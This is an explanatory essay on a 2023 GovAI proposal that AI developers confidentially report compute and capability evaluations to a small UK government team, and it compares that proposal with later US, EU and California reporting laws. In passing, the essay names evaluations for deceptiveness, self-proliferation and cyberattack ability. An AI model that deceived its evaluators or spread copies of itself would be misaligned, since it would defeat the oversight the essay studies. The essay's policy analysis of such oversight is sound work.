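# The 2023 proposal for AI developers to share information on foundation models with the UK government

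## Why the authors thought the government could not see AI advances coming

In June 2023, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the companies building the most capable AI models report regularly to a small team in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a policy unit in the British government's science ministry. The reports would cover what new models could do and how much computing power the companies used to build them. The scheme would be a voluntary pilot.

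The proposal appeared on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Posts on the blog give their authors' views, not GovAI's. GovAI dates the post 16 June 2023, which fits the authors' remark that three AI developers had promised the government early access to their models "this week". The prime minister had announced that promise on 12 June. Neither author gave a job title, but Whittlestone gave an e-mail address at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and Mulani gave one at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

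A foundation model is an AI model trained broadly enough to be used or adapted for many tasks. Familiar examples in 2023 were the models behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard. During training, a computer processes a vast amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. Developers have to budget for compute before training begins, but they find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

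### British AI policy in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy plans, on AI regulation. It planned for existing regulators to oversee AI by applying general principles, at first without new legislation. Foundation models fitted this plan badly, because a model with so many uses is unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. The government still thought it "premature" to regulate them specifically and preferred to monitor them through new central teams, which would track risks and look for emerging developments.

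Ministers suggested tracking the compute that developers used to train large language models, the foundation models that work with text, as one way to monitor AI. Compute is easier to assess than data or talent, and tracking it "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". They added that the measure might reveal less about who held powerful models if development became more open-source, and they asked the public whether measuring compute was a useful tool. Ministers had therefore published the idea of compulsory compute reporting, as a possibility, three months before Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary version and cited the passage in a footnote.

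It was less clear who in government would do the watching. The Office for Artificial Intelligence began as the team carrying out a 2018 agreement with the AI industry, and the Institute for Government, in *Artificial intelligence*, described it in autumn 2023 as overseeing the government's AI strategy. The Foundation Model Taskforce was newer and richer. Ministers gave it £100 million in April 2023, and it answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. But in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the press release announcing the money, ministers spoke mostly of building national capability and spreading safe models through the economy and public services. They did not give the Taskforce the job of collecting information from developers. (Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.)

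The AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, had already argued in an April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, that government had to be able to understand rapidly changing capabilities. The council observed that a small number of large companies led the technology, and warned of a gap that would become harder to close.

In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He did not explain how early the access would be or what it would cover. A week later, a reporter for The Next Web wrote in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had agreed to share. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that nobody had yet put the pledge into practice.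 They also doubted that early access alone would let the government see far enough ahead, since a model can be tested only once it exists, when most of its development is over.

In its *Data Policy Digest* of 27 June 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data listed the post in brackets directly after the pledge, as a look at what an information-sharing regime might involve. Whittlestone's think tank, CLTR, also put the idea formally to the science ministry, DSIT, in its response to the white paper. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* recommended a voluntary pilot covering the same two subjects, capability evaluations and compute.

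### The foresight gap

Mulani and Whittlestone thought the government could not see new AI capabilities before they arrived, a problem they called the "foresight gap". They argued that capabilities grow faster than governments can make policy, and that policy rushed out after a launch is worse than policy prepared in advance. They also argued that public information about how companies build foundation models is getting scarcer, but that the companies have the missing information and their leaders say they are willing to share it with policymakers. If they are right, the government should ask for the information and employ people who can interpret it.

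The claim about speed is the easiest to accept. When CLTR responded to the white paper about three months after its publication, CLTR's staff thought parts of the document were already at risk of becoming outdated. Officials have kept making the same complaint. Jade Leung is an adviser to the prime minister and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which now tests models for the UK. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, she said the speed of the technology relative to government keeps her up at night.

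Whether earlier knowledge leads to better policy is harder to establish. Mulani and Whittlestone's evidence is the aftermath of ChatGPT's launch, when they thought privacy regulators and education officials reacted hastily and in panic. This shows that governments were surprised, but not that they would have acted well with six months' warning, and the post contains no case in which advance information about an AI model improved a decision. Early warning could also cause premature alarm, because a worrying test result from a half-trained model may describe a fault that the developer will fix before release. In the white paper, ministers had just endorsed a government review's warning that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation.

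Whittlestone had already made much of the 2023 argument in an earlier paper with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems repeatedly over time. It described governments surprised by AI, forecast "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and proposed using compute as an early warning and starting with small pilot projects. Its examples of surprise included facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Yet researchers had worked on the technologies then affecting society for well over a decade and had published much of that work. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments could have followed this progress long before companies deployed the results. In those cases, too few officials were looking at the information already available, so more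 disclosure would not have helped without people to read it.

Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to the people making decisions, and they advised starting from a policy need that some identifiable part of government already had. Mulani and Whittlestone followed this advice in part by naming the standards bodies, regulators and security advisers who would receive the team's recommendations. But governments also need skilled staff, and in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the organisation's director described expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce". The second premise is therefore plausible only for a government that has both the staff to understand a report and an official ready to act on it.

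### From public information to private reports

The 2023 proposal consists almost entirely of confidential exchanges between AI developers and the government, whereas in their 2021 paper Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to work mainly from what anyone could find or buy. Officials would count research papers, follow scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), test products on the market, and work out compute from published papers. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out seeking any corporate information beyond what "a standard customer could expect to get". They allowed for some confidential exchanges about security threats, but their plan did not depend on them.

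Mulani and Whittlestone wrote that until 2023, developers disclosed compute and design details when they released large models. With GPT-4, OpenAI declined to share either, citing competition and safety. Without the relevant figures, officials could not work out a model's compute from its paper. Mulani and Whittlestone also thought that the time between developing a capability and announcing it might grow as companies adopted more safety checks before release, which would leave the government unaware of new capabilities for longer.

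Later measurements support the premise for compute but are more mixed in other areas. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. This appears to be a brief improvement followed by a sharp fall, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, presents it that way in the title of its summary, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

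The averages are weaker evidence than they look. For the 2025 edition, the team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and left nine unchanged, making several indicators stricter. The set of companies also changed, and included Chinese developers for the first time. Much of the earlier rise came from a change of method in 2024, when the team began asking companies to submit reports. In doing so, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

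Individual disclosures are a better guide. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects companies across the industry disclose least about. Companies do tend to publish evaluation results on both capabilities and risks, but seldom with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions will look more capable than it is. The index also gives credit for results published when a model is released, which is too late for a government to prepare for it.

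The New York Times reported in May 2026 that researchers at the government's own AI Security Institute receive no information about how companies train their leading models. The post had asked for this information three years earlier, and training is the subject on which companies disclose least to the public.

### What developers know, and what they would share

Companies hold the information because they must plan and pay for compute in advance, and they already test their models for their own purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, separately reached a compatible view. In *Regulating AI in the UK*, its researchers complained that government and regulators had limited information about foundation models. In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), they proposed that companies disclose facts such as compute under a standard, mandatory scheme,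 and share commercially sensitive information by agreement or by law.

The evidence that companies would share this information willingly is weak. Mulani and Whittlestone relied on a public interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". OpenAI had just withheld GPT-4's details from the public. The two positions are compatible, since a company may tell a government what it hides from competitors, but Altman's remark did not commit OpenAI or any other company to sharing information.

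The authors could have offered stronger evidence, because they had spoken to people at the companies while preparing the proposal. They held three rounds of interviews. The first was with researchers who had published on related questions, including some at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. The second was with British officials in five departments and agencies, including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Foreign Office and the competition regulator. The third was with staff at leading AI developers. The authors did not report how many people they interviewed, which companies these came from, what they asked or what anyone answered, and they attributed no claim in the post to an interview. The interviews show that they consulted the people who would write the reports and the people who would read them, but not that officials felt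 a foresight gap or that any company was ready to join.

### Whether compute and evaluations can predict anything

Even if developers willingly disclosed everything, the government would learn only what they themselves know. Sunak told the New York Times that when he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, the pace of development "was surprising even to them". A government that read every report would also be surprised, but it would learn of advances before the public did.

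Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers add compute, data and model size. These regularities, called scaling laws, are the basis for forecasting from compute. Someone who knows the size of the next training run can use them to estimate roughly how much better the model will be at predicting text. Whittlestone and Clark claimed only a "high-level indication" of what future systems could do, and they were right to be cautious, because a lower error rate does not show whether a model will be able to write working malicious software. The AI Council noted that some sophisticated abilities seemed to appear only in very large models. Such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Training compute has also become a less complete guide since 2023. Wan and colleagues describe a shift towards models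 that gain ability from extra calculation while answering a question, which training compute figures do not include.

Evaluations can detect a specific dangerous ability, but only in a model that already exists, and only if somebody thought to test for it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities but acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important ones and that work on mapping the threats is at an early stage. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (July 2023), Clark advised the Taskforce to evaluate models itself and to develop better tests, particularly for misuse that officials could check against classified information.

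Mulani and Whittlestone asked for both compute figures and test results, before, during and after training. Officials could learn from the compute figures that a larger model was coming, and from successive test results how its capabilities were developing. This information would help only modestly with prediction, but reports made before training starts would give officials valuable time to prepare, which tests of a finished model cannot.

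## What developers would report, when and to whom

Mulani and Whittlestone built their scheme around one document, the training run report. A company taking part would write one for each large new foundation model and send the government fuller versions as work on the model progressed. They compared it to a model card, the public summary of uses, test results and limits that a developer publishes once a model is out. Officials would get the first version of the training run report before the model existed, and only a few of them would see all of it.

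### What the report would contain

In the part on capabilities, the company would describe what it intended the model for and how the model scored on benchmarks for those tasks. It would also list every evaluation it had run, with the results. Some evaluations look for harmful tendencies, such as bias or deceptiveness. Others look for dangerous abilities, and the proposal names cyberattacks, weapon design and "self-proliferation", which means a model spreading copies of itself to other computers. The company would also report how big the testing effort was, who took part and what safeguards they used.

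A full list of test results would make it harder for a company to pass on only the reassuring ones. Details of the effort behind each test would help officials decide how far to trust the results. If outside specialists spend a month trying to get malicious software out of a model and fail, that is much stronger evidence than if two engineers fail after an afternoon. Safeguards matter because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

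In the part on compute, the company would report the total FLOP and the training time, for example in GPU hours (one hour of work by one AI chip). It would also give the number and type of chips, how it networked them, where they were and which firm provided them. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted this information mainly for forecasting, but also to track how efficiently companies use compute and to estimate the effect on the climate. For the climate estimate, they suggested that companies might report energy use directly.

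An official could learn from the 2023 list that a model was good at cyberattacks, but not what the company had done to stop customers from using it for them, or how well it guarded the model against theft. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a longer list that covers both, as well as training data, training objectives, accidents and near misses. Like the 2023 list, it covers planned training runs and test results.

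### Four stages and an invented example

Under the proposal, companies would report at four stages: before training, at intervals during it, before release and after release. They would, "if possible", give at least a month's notice before training and again before release.

The following example is invented. A company plans to train a model on 25,000 A100s, an Nvidia chip that can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another, so the company expects to get 35% of that speed. It plans to train for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

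25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

25,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 54 million GPU hours

Suppose also that the company's previous model took a tenth as much compute.

| Stage | What the company reports | What officials know |
|---|---|---|
| A month before training | Planned compute, chips and location; intended uses; the tests it plans to run | A model with ten times the compute of the last one is coming. Nobody can test it yet. |
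| Halfway through training | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP so far; the unfinished model completes 15% of the tasks in a hacking test, against 5% for the previous model | Hacking ability is rising, and the model has half its training still to come. |
| A month before release | Training took 100 days; the finished model completes 40% of the hacking tasks; results of all other tests | Security advisers have a month to prepare for a more capable hacking tool. |
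| After release | Outside researchers have found a way to raise the hacking score to 55% | The company's own tests understated the risk. |

Officials could use GPU hours to check the FLOP figure. At full speed, the chips would perform about 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 million GPU hours, so a total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is about 35% of the maximum, as the company expected. A much higher percentage would give officials reason to ask questions. When training overruns to 100 days, the total rises to 60 million GPU hours. If the FLOP figure stays the same, officials can work out that the chips ran at about 32% of full speed and that the company lost time rather than training a bigger model.

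If the company tests the model for three months after the planned 90 days of training, officials hear of it seven months before release. They will know little about the model's abilities at that point, but they can find out which tests the company plans and which parts of government have no one who can understand the results.

Findings can change between stages, which is a good reason to ask for updates. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. After more tests, OpenAI concluded two weeks later in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding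 each step. Officials who had received only the August finding would have known to prepare, but not whether Astra actually had these capabilities.

### Who in government would use the reports

The team would consist of a policy manager and two subject-matter experts. The experts might be seconded through a science ministry exchange programme or through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit working on data and AI. GovAI offered to take part in secondments or help arrange them. The proposal also listed GovAI among the outside organisations that might comment on the team's recommendations, so GovAI could have supplied an expert and then reviewed that expert's advice.

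Mulani and Whittlestone thought the Office for Artificial Intelligence was the natural host for the scheme. As alternatives, they suggested the Foundation Model Taskforce or a more independent body modelled on the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, through which British businesses and the National Cyber Security Centre exchange warnings about threats.

The team would turn the reports into advice for three groups:

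- **Standards bodies**, including CDEI, the AI Standards Hub and the British Standards Institution, could use it to write technical standards, such as the compute and capability levels at which a law should treat a model differently.
- **Regulators** of competition, communications, finance, personal data and equality could use it to write guidance on transparency and good practice.
- **Security and scientific advisers**, including the National Security Council and SAGE, the scientists who advise ministers in emergencies, could use it to plan for misuse and accidents.

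Kolt and colleagues later argued that a government body should receive such reports only if it has information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. A team of three does well on security, since few people could leak anything, but worse on competence. Kolt and colleagues' sample lists for cybersecurity and biology alone run from software components to the synthesis of dangerous pathogens, and two experts could hardly judge all of that. The same paper suggested that specialist cyber and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields. Mulani and Whittlestone preferred a single recipient, partly to spare companies from answering the same request several times. The team would also have had no power to act on what it learned and could only have advised bodies that did.

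Companies would worry about leaks, so the proposal included several protections. Only a few trusted members of the team would see unredacted reports. The team and the companies would also agree on who could use each piece of information and for what, under a protocol modelled on the Traffic Light Protocol, which the US cybersecurity agency uses. In that system, the sender marks information with a colour. Red limits it to the people who receive it directly, amber allows them to share it with colleagues and clients who need it, green allows sharing within a wider professional community, and clear sets no limit. A company might mark its chip numbers red and a warning about hacking ability amber.

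Later, the team might enforce these rules through software, using techniques that researchers call structured transparency. These let someone get the answer to an agreed question without seeing the rest of the data. For instance, a regulator could find out how many models had passed a certain level of compute that year without opening any company's report.

Because of these protections, a regulator and the academics the proposal suggests consulting would receive a recommendation without the evidence behind it. They would have to trust the three people who had read the reports, or persuade the companies to share more.

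### Why using a model cannot replace a report

The companies had promised Sunak access to their models, and Mulani and Whittlestone wanted them to provide it shortly before release, alongside the reports. The two argued that access alone would not be enough. Companies run some evaluations that the government lacks the staff or expertise to repeat, and officials cannot learn some facts, such as the compute a company used, by using the model. Officials can also read a report while the model is still in training.

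The argument from expertise was strong in 2023, but it depended on the government continuing to lack the skill to test models, and the AI Safety Institute soon set out to build that skill. The other two arguments still hold, and access to models can still come late. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

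Mulani and Whittlestone said only that officials might learn "some additional useful information" from access, which understates its value. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may report inaccurately, by accident or on purpose, and a government that has only their reports has little means of finding out. With access, government testers could repeat some of a developer's evaluations and try others the developer had not thought of, but they could not check the compute figures.

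Governments can also send people into the companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government regularly interview staff at AI companies and station auditors there, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. OpenAI has since started a similar arrangement, but with assessors it chose itself and who do not work for a government. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out arrangements for METR and three other organisations to work in a secure environment on its premises and talk to employees. Auditors or assessors inside a company can question the staff who wrote a report, which they could not do if they had only the report or the finished model.

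### Which models would count

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports only on new models above "some level of compute usage or general-purpose capability", but set no number for either. This was reasonable for a pilot, since the team and the companies could have agreed on one. But while a compute threshold can trigger the first report a month before training, a model that qualified on capability alone would enter the scheme partly or fully trained, too late for that report.

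Any fixed compute threshold would also become outdated quickly. *The Closing Window* collects estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year after the hypothetical run, another company could match its model with about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest estimated rate, or 3.5 × 10²³ at the fastest. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the original run but miss the later one.

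Models are also getting much cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. These prices show how soon almost anyone can afford an ability that was once expensive, but they are prices for using a model, so they do not show that the newer one took less compute to train.

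How much this matters depends on what the government wants to know. A cheap model that matches last year's best brings no new capability, so officials who had read last year's reports would know roughly what to expect from it. They would be less prepared for the number of people who could now build or use one. The capability trigger might catch such a model once someone had tested it, but only if its developer took part, and the authors invited only the leading companies. *The Closing Window* raises a harder problem: lowering the threshold will not help if small, unmonitored groups of chips become enough to train a dangerous model.

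The proposal tied two of its four stages to release, but companies use models internally before releasing them. Delaney and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 7 April. A report made a month before the GPT-4 launch would have reached officials about five months after OpenAI began using the model. A report made a month before the Mythos Preview announcement would have reached them eleven days after Anthropic began using it.

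Some models may never be released. Mills's sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Under the scheme, officials would hear about such models before and during training, but would not receive the pre-release report if the company never released the model. They would still learn more than a scheme based on release could tell them, and more than governments generally know now. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that governments lack basic visibility into how companies use AI internally.

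Delaney and colleagues recommend that a company report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Adding that stage to the 2023 timetable would close most of the gap and fit how at least one company already works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The report at that stage would need different contents, because the danger lies partly in what the company lets the model do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.

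The date internal use begins may come to matter for other rules too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to release the model to the public during the wait. To enforce either version, a government would need to know when training ended.

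The timetable suits a single long training run. Training now often has no clear start or end, because developers take a trained model and train it further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run at the frontier. Under the 2023 design, reports at intervals during training would cover further training of an unreleased model. It is unclear whether further training would turn a released model into a "new" one that requires another month's notice. A rule based on added compute would not settle this, because developers can change what a model does with little further training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. It would be better to ask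 for a new report when test results change markedly.

Some developers, including Meta, have published their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it and remove its protections. The scheme would work well until publication, and the month's notice would be more useful than usual because the company cannot take the weights back. Afterwards, the company would have little to report because it cannot see what people do with their copies, and the people who alter those copies would not be taking part. In the consultation response that recommended the pilot, CLTR also warned the government about misuse of widely accessible models, but it did not explain how the pilot would deal with them.

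Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, but happens without notice. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government may be much less able to respond to a dangerous model once someone leaks or steals its weights. Mulani and Whittlestone did not ask companies to report thefts, but Kolt and colleagues wanted a full incident report whenever an outsider gained access to a model's weights or an insider leaked them.

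## Should reporting be voluntary or required by law?

Under the 2023 scheme, a company could refuse to send any of these reports without penalty. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary scheme because the government could take up company leaders' offer to share information without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. A pilot would also help officials learn to read the reports and build working relationships with the companies. Its findings could later inform "an overall policy regime", so they left room for legislation once officials knew what to ask for.

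CLTR recommended the same pilot in its consultation response, but went further by saying the government should immediately start requiring all foundation model developers to meet technical standards. It expected the pilot to provide the information needed to design good regulation.

Mulani and Whittlestone argue in a footnote that mandatory or duplicate requests may reduce the quantity and quality of the information companies share. Duplicate requests are a nuisance, but a law can avoid them as easily as a pilot can, by naming a single recipient. The concern about compulsion is more serious, because a company that fears legal consequences may have its lawyers provide only what the law requires, while an engineer who is sharing voluntarily might mention a strange result that nobody asked about. However, they gave no evidence that this happens, and a fair comparison would also have to count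 the companies that volunteer nothing.

Kolt and colleagues point out that developers may not want to take the business risks of reporting unless they know that their competitors will report too. A law solves this by applying to all of them. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest a reciprocity rule, under which only companies that report would receive safety information from the others. Companies could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. This would make it expensive to leave, but companies would still have to choose to join. Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme had neither measure, so a company that joined would have gained little beyond goodwill and some influence over policy.

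### Leaks and avoided tests

If a report leaked, competitors could learn a company's plans, and criminals could learn what a model might help them do. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak, but keeping the plans of several rival companies in one office would make it an attractive target for spies.

Secondment adds to the problem, because seconded experts eventually leave. People in this field move easily between policy work and AI companies. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report on California's AI law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, had one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and another who has joined OpenAI. The UK team would have needed rules on where its staff could work next, but the proposal included none.

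A reporting scheme could also discourage companies from looking for danger. Suppose a company could spend a month testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen. If the test shows that it does, the result could delay the release, and a court might later treat it as proof that the company knew of the danger. If the company never runs the test, it has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues worry that a legal duty to disclose test results would have this effect. The effect would probably be weaker in a voluntary scheme, because a company could run the test and keep the result to itself.

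Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assuring companies that officials would use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protecting them from liability. Both would help, but a pilot would struggle to offer either. The team was supposed to advise regulators, including the competition and data protection regulators, which might want to investigate the same companies. Promising never to pass on evidence of wrongdoing would make the reports less useful, but an exception for serious dangers would give companies the most reason to fear reporting the results of the most important tests.

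Liability is even harder to address through voluntary reporting, because a government team can promise not to take a company to court, but only legislation can stop an injured customer from doing so. Kolt and colleagues therefore list liability protections, or "safe harbours", under regulation rather than voluntary reporting. These would protect a company from liability that arises from taking part, as some environmental and financial rules do. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a company could not escape responsibility for harm by reporting the risk beforehand.

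A law can also require companies to run the tests. The EU does this for the most capable models, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate advanced AI. Companies could still run weak tests, but Schuett and colleagues think regulators should define the testing duty only loosely for now, because the science is young and each company knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities.

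### What companies did with their promises

The main objection to voluntary reporting is that a company can stop reporting, delay it or send only what suits it, and officials have no way to check. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in July 2023 that a government relying on outsiders to monitor AI could get a skewed picture, because companies' commercial interests would shape what they made available. Companies have since made enough promises to governments to test this objection against their record.

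In July 2023, a month after the post appeared, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including one to share information about matters such as dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with government, and they received it for signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Their scores are therefore not evidence that they sent anything like a training run report.

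These scores may be too low because most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish proof, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. But the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and the public cannot tell how much, if anything, the other fourteen companies told officials.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their written plans for managing catastrophic risks, rather than their conduct. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. The median overall score was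 18%.

One criterion scores information sharing with other companies and with government together. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom. Amazon scored 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, including OpenAI at 10%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's score with caution.

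Even the best promises would have given British officials little information. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger protection, and G42 promised its more detailed information to the UAE government. However, Anthropic also promised to share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organisations such as AI safety institutes.

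OpenAI did badly on written promises but was one of only two companies with public evidence of sharing. A company that does more than it has promised can stop without breaking its word. Other companies did less than they had promised. Six that agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies can also rewrite their promises within six months, so a government cannot plan around them. xAI weakened its framework between February and August 2025, replacing a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so.

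### How others responded to the proposal

The British government does not appear to have replied publicly to the post. Its support came mostly from people close to its authors. CLTR is Whittlestone's organisation. Schuett and colleagues cite the post in a footnote as an example of a special information-sharing arrangement with government, but four of the five worked at GovAI, which published the post. Kolt and colleagues do not cite it, though they thank Mulani for comments, and two of them also worked at GovAI. The citation and the thanks show that researchers in the field knew of the proposal or knew one of its authors, but not that the proposal changed anyone's mind.

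Schuett and colleagues are more willing than Mulani and Whittlestone to use the law. They recommend that regulators begin with broad principles for most safety practices but set fairly specific rules for reporting. They argue that it is already fairly clear what governments need to know, and that companies that want to protect their intellectual property have a reason to disclose too little. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for national databases of advanced models, would also make reporting compulsory, but its deadline is public deployment, much later than the first training run report.

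A month after the post, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the law should eventually require reports, but that the government could start with voluntary arrangements or contracts. Contracts would have suited Britain well in 2023 because the government could have negotiated them quickly with the three companies that had already promised access, and a company that broke one would have faced legal consequences. The institute also wanted companies to notify the government when they began large training runs. The reports it proposed would have covered more than the 2023 pilot, including access to training data and information about suppliers, and would have applied to all powerful foundation models available in the UK, not just new ones from leading developers.

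### What laws have required since

The United States was quick to make reporting compulsory. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As Kolt and colleagues explain, the order initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. It did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

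The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. The table compares these rules, as originally adopted, with the main items in the training run report.

| Item in the 2023 proposal | US order of October 2023 | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
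|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Planned and current training | Notice within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will pass it | None |
| Compute | Exact figures left to later rules | FLOP, training time and energy use, in records that the AI Office can request | No figure, but the law covers only models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Test results | Results of red-team tests | Results in the same records, and in a report due by release | Published summary of catastrophic risk assessments, due by release |
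| Updates after release | Continuing reports | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |

Whether a company must report a model depends heavily on the threshold. The invented company in the earlier example planned to use 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it intended to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the European Commission, perhaps before training began, since it had already planned the compute. It would not have to report the model under the American or Californian rules, whose thresholds are higher.

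The US order came closest to the early warning that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted, but it lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House stayed in place. Compulsory reporting therefore does not always outlast voluntary commitments, at least when it depends on one president's order.

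The EU rules match the contents of the training run report best but still differ in timing. Officials can learn of a large training run early, but they may see few details before release unless they ask for them. It is too soon to know whether companies report more frankly under these rules. The Act delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until August 2026, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better.

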